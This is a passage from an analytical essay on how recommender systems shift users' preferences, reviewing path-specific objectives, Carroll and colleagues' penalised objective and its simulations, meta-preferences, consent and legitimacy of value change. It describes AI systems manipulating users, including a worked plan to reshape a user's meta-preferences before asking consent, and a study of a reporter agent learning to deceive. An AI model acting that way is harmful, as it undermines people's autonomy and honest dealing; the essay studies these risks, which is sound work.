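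Some drift remained under every method, and even choosing articles at random caused some. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender repeatedly shows them the same topics. Their interests are therefore not stable, and good recommendations shift them even if the system has no incentive to. Only articles change interests here, so compared with having no recommender, the whole shift is induced. The objective removed only the part that came from selecting recommenders by how predictable users were after the recommenders had influenced them.

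In the ice-cream example, a penalty for barging provides an independent standard for judging the agent. Farquhar and colleagues offer no such standard for the recommender, because they do not know how it should behave towards users' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the objective reduces drift, but not that the remaining drift is harmless.

### How systematic influence can remain

Random side effects might roughly cancel out over time, but influence can remain systematic even without an incentive. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) show how this can happen, using the example of a mobile game that matches new players with opponents to sell them weapons.

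Suppose a longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good. If a new player loses to an expert using the mace, she comes to overrate it and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead her, designers have the system predict purchases as if her opinion of the weapons had not changed. But watching the expert also teaches her how to use a mace. In the data, learning to use the mace and overrating it always occur together, so there are no examples of players with the new skill and the old opinion.

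The system could attribute the purchases to the change in opinion, in which case the remedy works. It could equally well attribute them to the change in skill. It would then predict a mace purchase even with the player's opinion held fixed, and it would keep matching new players with mace-wielding experts. Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to mutual information, meaning that each variable carries information about the other. When it is present, they expect that such remedies will either leave some of the manipulation in place or make the system's behaviour unpredictable.

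The same could happen to Ruth. Political posts increase both her interest in politics and her knowledge of it. If the system learns to predict her clicks from her knowledge, holding her interest at its default value will not change what the system recommends.

Causal-incentives researchers agreed in reply that such side effects are possible. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. That seems right, since the player couldn't tell such an agent from one that manipulates deliberately. A commenter on the post proposed holding the player's skill at its default value too. But the more channels designers hold at their defaults, the less the system can do its job, and the commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

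Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise her. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work. They add that stability is an empirical matter of degree and hard to prove, although a single example can show that a state is unstable. In response, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives more broadly to include influence that would otherwise count as an accidental side effect.

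### Where a historical theory would disagree

A path-specific objective is meant to stop a system from using someone's preferences as a means to a higher score. As with the frozen user model, a side effect could still be objectionable under a historical theory, for example if Ruth acquires a taste for outrage through repetition alone. Stability does not rule out this objection, because stability concerns whether the resulting preferences are bad, not how she came to have them.

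The objective can also be too strict. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests it in a game where one player sees a number and sends a report to another, who bets on what the number is. The reporter usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Blocking the path from the report to the bet prevented deception, but it also removed the reporter's reason to send a useful report, so the reporter learned nothing.

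Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. With the shield, the reporter learned to report honestly. The check was exhaustive, which may be impractical outside such small games. It also required a definition of deception. To use a shield for preferences, designers would similarly have to define which ways of changing someone's preferences are acceptable, the question the path-specific objective was meant to avoid.

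Designers could come closer to a historical theory by blocking fewer paths. In the graph of Ruth's month, they could block the direct arrow from Feed to Interest and leave open the path through Reflection. The system would then gain by giving her something to think about, but not by repetition. However, the designers would need a way to measure her reflection, which the system would again have an incentive to steer.

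## Estimating preference shifts and penalising them

Removing a recommender's incentive to shift preferences does not stop the shifts it causes by accident. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that, before a platform deploys a new recommender, its engineers estimate how it will change users' preferences, judge whether the changes look unwanted, and if necessary train it with a penalty for causing them. The penalty applies whether or not the recommender gains from the shift.

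### Predicting preferences under an untried recommender

The method starts from a hidden Markov model of the user. At each step the user has an internal state, z, which contains her preferences, u, and everything else that affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects the feed to show next. The recommender shows a slate, she picks an item, and her next state depends on her old state and the slate. The platform logs only the slates and her choices, so her state is hidden.

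If engineers knew the rule by which the state changes, they could calculate how probable each set of preferences is at any later time. Carroll and colleagues use that calculation as a benchmark, since no estimate from the logs alone could be expected to beat it. Real engineers don't know the rule, so they train a transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences, to stand in for it:

1. The transformer reads a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences.
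2. The assumed choice model, in which people usually but not always pick what they value most, turns that distribution and the next slate into a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the transformer until the choices that users really made come out as probable as possible.

The second step averages the choice model's predictions over all the preferences the user might have:

P(choice | history, slate) = Σᵤ P(choice | u, slate) × P(u | history)

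Without ever being given the true preferences, the transformer learns to output preferences that would explain the clicks if the choice model were right.

To predict how a new recommender would affect Ruth's preferences, engineers feed her real history into the transformer and let the new recommender pick a slate. They sample a choice from the transformer's predicted probabilities, add the slate and the choice to her history as if they had happened, and repeat. Averaging many runs gives the expected course of her preferences without exposing any user to the new recommender. The simulated histories may be unlike anything in the training data, so the method works best with logs from many different past recommenders.

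Ruth's present preferences already reflect the old recommender's influence. Carroll and colleagues estimate how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start by training a second network to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to predict how they would change from there. This resembles Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual. But the second network recovers only Ruth's initial preferences, not the rest of her internal state or the chance events of her month. The estimate is therefore closer to an average for users who started with the same preferences than to a counterfactual about Ruth.

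### Measuring the shift

Carroll and colleagues list a few ways preferences could develop over time that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call safe shifts. They treat any large departure from these as a warning, rather than trying to define bad shifts.

The method treats two kinds of preference shift as safe. One is no shift, where preferences stay as they were at the start. The other is natural preference shifts, the changes a user would undergo with a recommender that shows random items. Random slates are meant to roughly approximate an ideal in which the user could see and digest all content, and so had full control over how her preferences developed. It is debatable whether they make a fair comparison. The list of safe shifts is also incomplete, so the method will flag some shifts that are harmless or that users would welcome if asked.

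The distance between the induced course and a safe one is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences under the new recommender, and vₜ is her preferences under the safe shift. Suppose the first number in each list stands for politics and the second for football. Ruth picks a purely political post, (1, 0). Her induced preferences are (0.9, 0.1) and her safe ones would have been (0.5, 0.5). The post is worth 0.9 to her and would have been worth 0.5, so the distance is 0.4.

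If she had picked a football post, (0, 1), the result would have been 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If she had picked one post of each kind over two steps, the total would be zero, even though her preferences had moved just as far at both steps. D is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, which is never negative and is zero only between identical points. D measures how much more a user values what she picks than she would have valued it with safe preferences. It will usually be positive after a large shift, because people mostly pick what they now like. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could replace it.

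### Recommending to three versions of a user

The penalised objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each distance. Let A be the value of the chosen items to the user as she now is, B their value under her initial preferences, and C their value under natural preference shifts. With weights w₁ and w₂, the objective is

A − w₁(A − B) − w₂(A − C) = (1 − w₁ − w₂)A + w₁B + w₂C.

If both weights are one third, this is a third of A + B + C. Carroll and colleagues use that equally weighted sum in their experiments. The recommender has to suit three sets of preferences for Ruth. Suppose her preferences are now (0.9, 0.1), started at (0.2, 0.8), and would have been (0.5, 0.5) with random posts.

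| Post | Value to Ruth now | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Football (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| The politics of football (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

A recommender that maximises engagement alone would want her to pick the political post, while the penalised one prefers the mixed post.

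The last two terms resemble path-specific objectives. Scoring items by Ruth's initial preferences is close to Farquhar and colleagues' fixed state, and scoring them by natural preference shifts is close to their policy baseline. However, the penalised objective still includes actual engagement, so the system scores higher with any shift that raises actual engagement by more than it lowers the other two terms combined.

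The system can also gain by preventing shifts. The objective scores the items Ruth actually picks, which depend on her current preferences. If the system keeps her preferences from changing, she will go on choosing things she liked at the start, which raises B. Krueger and colleagues warned about this kind of incentive. Carroll and colleagues accept that penalising only departures from initial preferences would produce a system that actively tries to keep people the same, and they describe the mixture of terms as a way of hedging their bets.

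### Results with simulated users

No log records a person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are points on a circle, and an item is worth most to a user whose preferences lie at the same angle. The items cover the circle evenly. Users' initial preferences are centred around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

The users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues. Users drift towards whatever preferences would be most convenient given what they expect the feed to contain, and they expect more of whatever dominated the last slate. Bernheim and colleagues use the theory to explain, among other things, sour grapes, which Elster illustrates with the fox.

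Carroll and colleagues also built in two regions that attract users, around 80° and 270°. Users there are more reliable than others at picking what they value most, especially near 270°, so a recommender that maximises engagement does better with them. When the recommender shows random items, most users drift towards 80°. Unpenalised reinforcement learning drives them towards 270° instead, and a myopic recommender does the same to a lesser degree.

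In the first test, the recommenders and the evaluation had access to the true rule for how preferences change. The scores are totals over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
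| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that the same users would have valued negatively under their initial or natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, which seems to understate it. By comparison, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that Netflix would lose 16% of its engagement if it recommended titles at random. The two studies measure engagement differently, but few platforms would willingly accept a loss of roughly that size. The penalised system compares better with the myopic recommender, earning only about 8% less.

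The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The rise shows that the training worked and that the objective leaves room for a fair amount of engagement, but not that users are better off. Carroll and colleagues also plot users' preferences over time, and their plots show the unpenalised recommender crowding those preferences into one small region, which many people would find worrying in a political feed. But the case for the penalised recommender is still that it keeps preferences close to trajectories its designers had already called safe.

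The table also shows a negative distance from initial preferences for penalised reinforcement learning, 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Its users valued their choices less than they would have at the start, and the objective rewards this more than no shift.

### Results with learned dynamics

A real platform would have to rely on the transformer. Carroll and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train it and the rest to test it. Half came from a recommender that picked slates at random from a set in which each slate concentrated on one kind of item, and half from one that showed an even mix of all kinds 80% of the time. These data are helpful because estimating natural preference shifts requires predicting how users respond to the even mix, which is what the random recommender shows.

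The transformer predicted users' next preferences almost as well as the benchmark. It also reproduced how preferences changed on average under the random recommender, although its counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than its other predictions. Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders entirely on the transformer's simulated users and tested them with the true rule. In these tests, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

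Engineers at a real platform could not run that last test, so they would have to use the transformer to judge the recommenders as well. Engagement minus the value under natural shifts gives the distance from natural preference shifts, both the actual distance and the transformer's estimate of it.

| Reinforcement-learning recommender | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained with the true rule | 8.58 | 3.53 |
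| Unpenalised, trained on the transformer's users | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised, trained with the true rule | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalised, trained on the transformer's users | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The estimates correctly put both unpenalised recommenders well above both penalised ones, which is the result Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But the estimates understate the two large shifts by roughly 40% and 60%, probably because those recommenders push users into situations that are rare in the logs. The method may therefore be good enough to choose between two recommenders but still miss a dangerous one if engineers use a fixed threshold. For example, a threshold of 6 would have flagged neither unpenalised recommender, although the actual shifts were above 6 for both.

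### What identifies a hidden preference

The method relies mainly on the choice model to connect clicks to preferences. Carroll and colleagues considered learning this model from the data too, but the standard algorithm assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and that its number of dimensions is known. They argue that assuming only how people choose improves on earlier work, which assumed the whole rule by which preferences change.

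A wrong choice model can lead to an estimated preference shift when preferences have not changed. Suppose half the posts on Ruth's slates are political and half are about football, and she goes from picking politics 50% of the time to picking it 73% of the time. With β = 1, the choice model implies that the value she places on politics, relative to football, has risen by 1. Now suppose a new recommender has started to put political posts at the top of the screen, where any post gets 2.7 times as many clicks. This position effect alone would take her from 50% to 73%, so her preferences have not changed. The estimated shift would also seem to be caused by the new recommender, because it began when the recommender was introduced.

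Carroll and colleagues tested a choice model that was wrong about how reliably users choose in different parts of the circle. The preference estimates were still fairly accurate, but they got worse as the model's error grew. The wrong model also predicted choices less accurately, so engineers could compare several choice models on held-out clicks and keep the one that predicts best. This might catch the mistake about the top of the screen, if the logs record positions and the positions vary.

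Comparing predictions can't distinguish a stronger preference from more reliable choice, because both would produce the same clicks. The simulation avoids this ambiguity by giving every user preferences of the same strength. Several distributions over preferences may still fit the same choices, but Carroll and colleagues found that restricting the transformer's output to a few bell-shaped curves around the circle was enough to recover roughly the right one. They could check this only because they had created the users and so knew their true preferences.

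The slates also have to vary. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) prove that a user's ratings determine her initial preferences, at least among nearby possibilities, if the recommended items span the space of preferences. Their proof assumes a favourable case in which the platform sees exact ratings and knows how preferences change. If Ruth sees only politics and football, the platform can't learn about her interest in gardening from her ratings. A recommender that narrows her feed to what she clicks on therefore reduces what anyone can learn about her other tastes.

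People's knowledge of their own tastes is limited in a similar way. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents an economic model in which consumers infer their tastes from what they have consumed and learn little from further experiences that resemble past ones. If Ruth's feed finally shows her some gardening posts and she begins to pick them, the hidden-state model may record a preference shift, while she might say that she had discovered a taste she already had.

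### Rules for how preferences change

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) divides models of preference change into those that take their rule of change from existing theory and those that learn it from data. Most take it from theory, and the choice of theory matters a great deal.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns several findings from psychology into equations. These include mere exposure, where people come to like what they see often, and hedonic adaptation, where their preferences return to a fixed baseline whatever they see. Dean and Morgenstern model biased assimilation, where people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Consider a user who mildly dislikes politics, with preferences of (−0.6, 0.8), and who sees one political post, (1, 0). Each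 rule updates the user's preferences at a rate of 0.1.

| Rule | Change in preferences | Interest in politics afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | A tenth of the way towards the post | −0.44 |
| Biased assimilation | Away from the post, in proportion to her dislike | −0.64 |
| Hedonic adaptation | A tenth of the way towards her baseline, here −0.2 | −0.56 |

The same post makes her like politics more under the first rule and less under the second. Under the third, her preferences follow the same course whichever recommender is used, so the induced preference shift is zero by definition.

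Experiments support some of these effects. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra view of an unfamiliar product raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar it was. Such experiments are short and mostly take place outside recommender systems, and Curmei and colleagues did not test their equations on a platform's data. They do derive testable predictions. For example, in their version of operant conditioning, people respond to whether an item is better or worse than they have come to expect, which makes ratings swing up and down over time. Curmei and colleagues found no report of such swings in the psychological literature.

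They also criticise Carroll and colleagues for using Bernheim and colleagues' theory without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers. The criticism seems right, but it affects the test more than the method, because the transformer would be trained to learn whatever rule real users follow. The simulation's scores, including the 30% loss of engagement, depend on the theory.

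Dean and Morgenstern show that if a recommender keeps showing someone any one item that she likes even slightly, biased assimilation draws her preferences towards it and her ratings approach the maximum. They therefore propose keeping preferences stationary instead. Always showing the available item closest to her initial preferences fails, because she drifts towards it. A random mix of items can work if their pulls cancel out on average, provided that the catalogue is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time. Stationary preferences are their entire objective, but Carroll and colleagues consider them a very crude choice of safe shift. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) also looks for stable points, but chooses among them by weighing clicks against the consumption of harmful content. Its tests combine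 real film data with simulated behaviour.

Learning the rule from data brings a different problem, as *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows. In its causal graph, unobserved events, such as a pregnancy, change a user's preferences, and her preferences determine what she buys or reviews. The paper acknowledges that her past interactions can also change her preferences, but its graph leaves that arrow out. Adding the arrow reduced the share of users' later choices that the model ranked in its top ten, from 5.3% to 4.6% on Yelp restaurant reviews and from 7.2% to 5.7% on Amazon books.

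They suggest that the effect is weak for most users and that the extra parameters lead to overfitting. They may well be right, and dropping the arrow is reasonable for predicting purchases. But without it the graph has no path from what the system shows to what the user wants, so the model attributes every preference shift to something else. A model can therefore be causal, learned from real data and good at prediction, and still be unable to represent an induced preference shift.

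### What has been tried on real logs

The closest real-world counterpart to Carroll and colleagues' method is the Netflix study, in which Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model to two million users and about 7,000 titles. Like Carroll and colleagues' transformer, the model summarises a user's history as their current preferences and passes that summary through a choice model. The choice model includes a bonus for recommended titles, which helps to avoid attributing the effect of a title's prominence to the user's taste. To estimate the bonus, Zielnicki and colleagues assume that recommendations are as good as random after accounting for the recommender's information about the user and the titles.

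Zielnicki and colleagues also checked some of the model's predictions against a randomised experiment, in which Netflix raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories and the researchers measured which titles users switched between. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measurements. This is much better evidence than a simulation can give, but it concerns what people watch when recommendations change, not what they come to like. The researchers explicitly do not try to separate the effect of past viewing on later choices from lasting differences in taste. Their figure of 16% is therefore an estimate of how much less people would watch with random recommendations, and doesn't show how their preferences would develop.

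Estimating natural preference shifts requires some data on random recommendations, and ordinary logs are a poor substitute. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) uses KuaiRand, a public dataset from a video platform that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. It compares the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under both conditions. Users watched 34% of a video on average when the ordinary recommender chose it, and 13% when it was inserted at random. Most of the gap remained when each video was compared with itself across the two conditions, presumably because the recommender shows a video to the people most likely to enjoy it.

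KuaiRand has two drawbacks for Carroll and colleagues' method. It does not record where in the list a video appeared, so a choice model could not correct for position. The random videos also appeared one at a time in otherwise personalised feeds. The data can therefore show how people respond to a random video, but not how their preferences would have changed under a random recommender, because nobody used one for long enough.

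A lasting change in behaviour may also occur without a change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform showed some users late-night clips of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated these users' appetite for celebrity content, raised its estimate when they responded to the clips, and kept serving them more. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues' model could in principle distinguish this from a preference shift, because it predicts each choice from the slate the user saw. If people still pick the same things from the same slates, their behaviour has changed because the slates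 have, not because their preferences have.

Researchers could also check the preference shifts that a model infers from clicks against dated records of what users say they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines six months of logs from a news app whose users state their interests when they join and can revise them later. However, the app's user table keeps only each person's current profile, so the earlier answers are lost.

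## Adding the user's own view of how preferences change

Dated records of what users want could show that their preferences had shifted, but not whether they welcomed the shift. Ashton and Franklin think the causal methods all neglect this. They argue that some people like how a recommender changes them, but that the frozen user model, path-specific objectives and Carroll and colleagues' penalty do not distinguish these people from the rest.

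One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole area of cooking. Suppose that seeing mushroom recipes in his feed raises the value he places on them from −0.5 to 0.3. Seeing political quarrels in her feed raises the value Ruth places on them by the same amount, but she would rather not care about them. Neither person's preferences would have changed if their feeds had shown random items. When he picks a recipe and she picks a quarrel, Carroll and colleagues' distance from natural preference shifts is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8 for both, so the penalty discourages both changes equally. Better estimates would not help, because the two cases have the same causes and numbers and differ in what each person thinks of the change.

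The frozen user model also fails him because a recommender that predicts clicks from his original tastes has no reason to show him mushroom recipes. Ashton and Franklin consider a system harmful if it denies users a change they want, since this could trap them with preferences they would like to lose.

### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. This definition includes meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin name the four ways a meta-preference can combine with an ordinary preference.

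| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that someone enjoys but wishes she didn't is a guilty pleasure, and so are Ruth's political quarrels. A person who hates exercise and dislikes that about himself has a guilty hatred.

The wish to like mushrooms differs from guilt about enjoying a film because it concerns what the author will prefer in the future. Someone can feel that guilt without wanting to stop enjoying the film. Ashton and Franklin admit that the difference seems slight, but it matters for recommenders, which can only affect what people will like next.

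A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's own preferences change. A person might be glad to acquire a taste for mushrooms by cooking with them, but object to acquiring it from subliminal advertising. Franklin and colleagues argue that a change can therefore be wrong even if the person wanted the result. They cite Colburn's argument about influences that people are unaware of, and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which prohibited harmful subliminal techniques.

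Franklin and colleagues also draw on published advice about ethical influence, such as Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They conclude that there is strong reason to prefer non-manipulative processes. But this is a claim about what people ought to prefer, and some people prefer otherwise. A man who asks an app to condition him, without any reflection, into flossing every night also has a preference about how his preferences change. Christman refused to list bad processes for much the same reason.

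Franklin and colleagues argue that serving the preferences a person would have after calm, informed and rational reflection does not avoid these complications. Their reason is that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments, so specifying the conditions for reflection already relies on a meta-preference. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they give no rule for weighing the two.

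### What clicks leave out

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's theory to recommenders and argues that they cannot infer second-order desires from ordinary behaviour. A platform records the same twelve-second pause on a video whether the user wants more such videos or thinks them a waste of time, so Brown concludes that it would have to ask the user.

This is mostly right, although behaviour can reveal a meta-preference if people have a way to act on it. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, but the experiment was about how much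 they used their phones, not what they would like to enjoy seeing there.

### Asking before changing someone

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences should ask her before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which lets viewers avoid content they would rather not see, even though it doesn't predict a film's effect on them. The system could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If these included a taste for 1970s musicals and she said this was wrong, it could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly instead of a new preference.

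They did not build such a recommender. To ask an informed question, it would need a forecast like the one from Carroll and colleagues' transformer, which underestimated the largest shifts by roughly half. Its warnings would then most understate the changes that mattered most. Choosing when to ask would also be difficult. If each of a hundred posts would raise Ruth's interest in politics by 0.05 points, she might reasonably agree to each one and still refuse the five-point change they add up to. She would need to consent to a way of choosing posts over several months, which few people would find easy to imagine.

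People also can't request changes they have not thought of. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters and a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably not have seen any of this if the services had shown her only what she asked for. Brown suggests that the system could instead point out the pattern it has found and ask whether she would like to see more. House's preferences may not have changed at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, tells its coders not to count it as value distortion when an AI helps someone discover values they already held.

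Ashton and Franklin themselves identify a more serious problem: a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then get her consent. Suppose Ruth clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.5, and would click on political ones with probability 0.8 if she became polarised. The recommender must get her agreement before it makes her more political, and there is a 10% chance she would agree. It could first spend a week showing her posts that make political obsession look admirable. She would click on these with probability only 0.4, but they would raise the chance that she agrees to 90%.

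| Plan | Clicks per post this week | Expected clicks per post next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show apolitical posts, then ask | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Change her view of politics, then ask | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 | 1.17 |

A recommender that plans two weeks ahead would choose the second plan. The consent rule has created a new path, Posts → Meta-preference → Consent → Clicks, which by Everitt and colleagues' criterion gives the recommender a possible instrumental control incentive on her meta-preference. Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easy it would be to change people's meta-preferences, but they expect them to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change even that. This stability would mainly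 protect against accidental changes, because meta-preferences could be stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense and still be manipulable.

### Does approval restore the historical condition?

Endorsing a preference means having a meta-preference for it, which is a hierarchical condition. Beth is glad that she now loves philosophy, so a recommender that checked only her meta-preferences would not detect a problem.

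Preferences about how one's own preferences change come closer to Christman's 1991 requirement that the person not resist the process by which a preference forms. Beth would have objected to the brainwashing beforehand, whatever she thinks of philosophy now. But a preference about processes is still only an attitude, so we can use it to learn about another preference's history only by comparing it with how that preference actually formed.

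A causal graph can provide that comparison. In one version of Ruth's month, the feed raised her interest in politics by three points, two directly and one by making her reflect. If she is happy to be changed by reflection but not by repetition, she would welcome only one of those three points. We need both the graph and her attitude to work this out, so adding her attitude improves the model. Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences necessary for any framework on the ethics of preference change, but their causal diagram leaves them out. It connects preferences only to behaviour, capability and "choice architecture", the environment in which people choose.

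But Ruth's attitude also has causes. Suppose some of the posts made fun of people who overthink things, and by the end of the month she no longer minds being changed by repetition. If we ask her then, she welcomes all three points. We could use the attitude she had at the start, but that would disregard any good reasons she had for changing it, and earlier feeds may have shaped that attitude too. We could use the attitude she would have had with a different feed, but we would have to choose that feed. Or we could ask how she would like her attitudes to processes to change, but we would face the same question about her answer.

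Adding the variable therefore meets one of the historical requirements, that the person's view of the process should count. But another requirement, that the influence not be distorting, now applies to the person's review of the process, since the influence they are reviewing may have distorted their judgment of it. Christman excludes this by placing separate conditions on the person's reflection. A model would need its own variable for these conditions, and Ruth's approval cannot serve as that variable, because a distorting influence would produce approval too.

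A more practical obstacle is that people can't object to an influence they haven't noticed unless someone tells them about it. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest that a change in values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment in which a biased AI writing assistant influenced people's opinions of social media, and most of them didn't notice the bias.

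A platform could do so by showing Ruth how her feed and her clicks had changed since the spring and asking what she thought. This would turn part of Christman's hypothetical test into a real one. But the account would have to be accurate. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative and reacts by limiting contact with her conservative relatives. In fact the system chose the posts because of where she lives, so her firm attitude to her own history is based on a false account of it.

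### Whether the person could have changed course

The AI researcher Nora Ammann looks at the process by which preferences change instead of the person's approval of it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Her warning against preventing legitimate changes covers the author who wants to like mushrooms.

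Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe how a change came about, whatever one thinks of the resulting values. She proposes two related criteria: how far the person determined the process themselves, and how far they remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. Three examples of people who come to love jazz illustrate these criteria.

- Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that there is something valuable in it. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he appreciates it, and he could have stopped at any time.
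- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not. Ammann considers Finley's case ambiguous. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and a recommender built for profit may encourage compulsive viewing, but the recommender did not coerce Finley as the cult coerced Elsa.

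A causal model can represent the ability to change course more easily than approval. We could let Finley choose at each step whether to stop watching, and ask whether their interest would have levelled off if they had stopped. Their later enthusiasm for jazz doesn't affect the answer, so the criterion avoids some of the regress. But being free to stop does little for someone who, like Weimer's second addict, never considers stopping. To exclude such cases, a model would again need a variable for the person's capacity to reflect.

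The criterion may also be too strict. Someone might sensibly choose a change that she cannot interrupt, much as she might cross a bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Mele allows for this by excusing bypassing that the person arranged herself. Ammann acknowledges the objection and accepts that her view would rule out some changes that many people would call good, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. She thinks that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. She bases her account on examples, presents it as provisional, and doubts that self-determination is all there is to legitimacy.

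### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to turn ideas like these into constraints on an AI system. They treat a person's preferences as a state with four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (including long-term commitments) and abstract values. Ruth may at once want to read one more quarrel, plan to finish a report, think of herself as a calm person and value honesty.

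At each step, the model includes the state of the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and her beliefs (b). The AI takes an action (a) within an interaction structure (m), which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. Together these determine the probabilities of the next world state, preferences and beliefs. The AI tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, using only policies that respect five "meta-preferences".

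| Meta-preference | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between layers of preference stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within set distances of a baseline trajectory |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences are not expected to grow |
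| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open |

Kanwal and Tran write formulas for the first four and describe the fifth only in words. They take the term "meta-preference" from Franklin and colleagues, who use it for something that belongs to the user, but they use it for a limit that designers impose on the system. The user's own verdict enters mainly through reflective endorsement.

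That verdict comes from the preferences Beth has at the end, so she would pass. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Franklin and Ashton co-wrote, points out that when someone's values change, and she has not simply learned more, the later values are in no sense better informed. It is then unclear why her final values should decide the matter.

Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to catch Beth's case. Let π be the AI's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The gap between them at time t is

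Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

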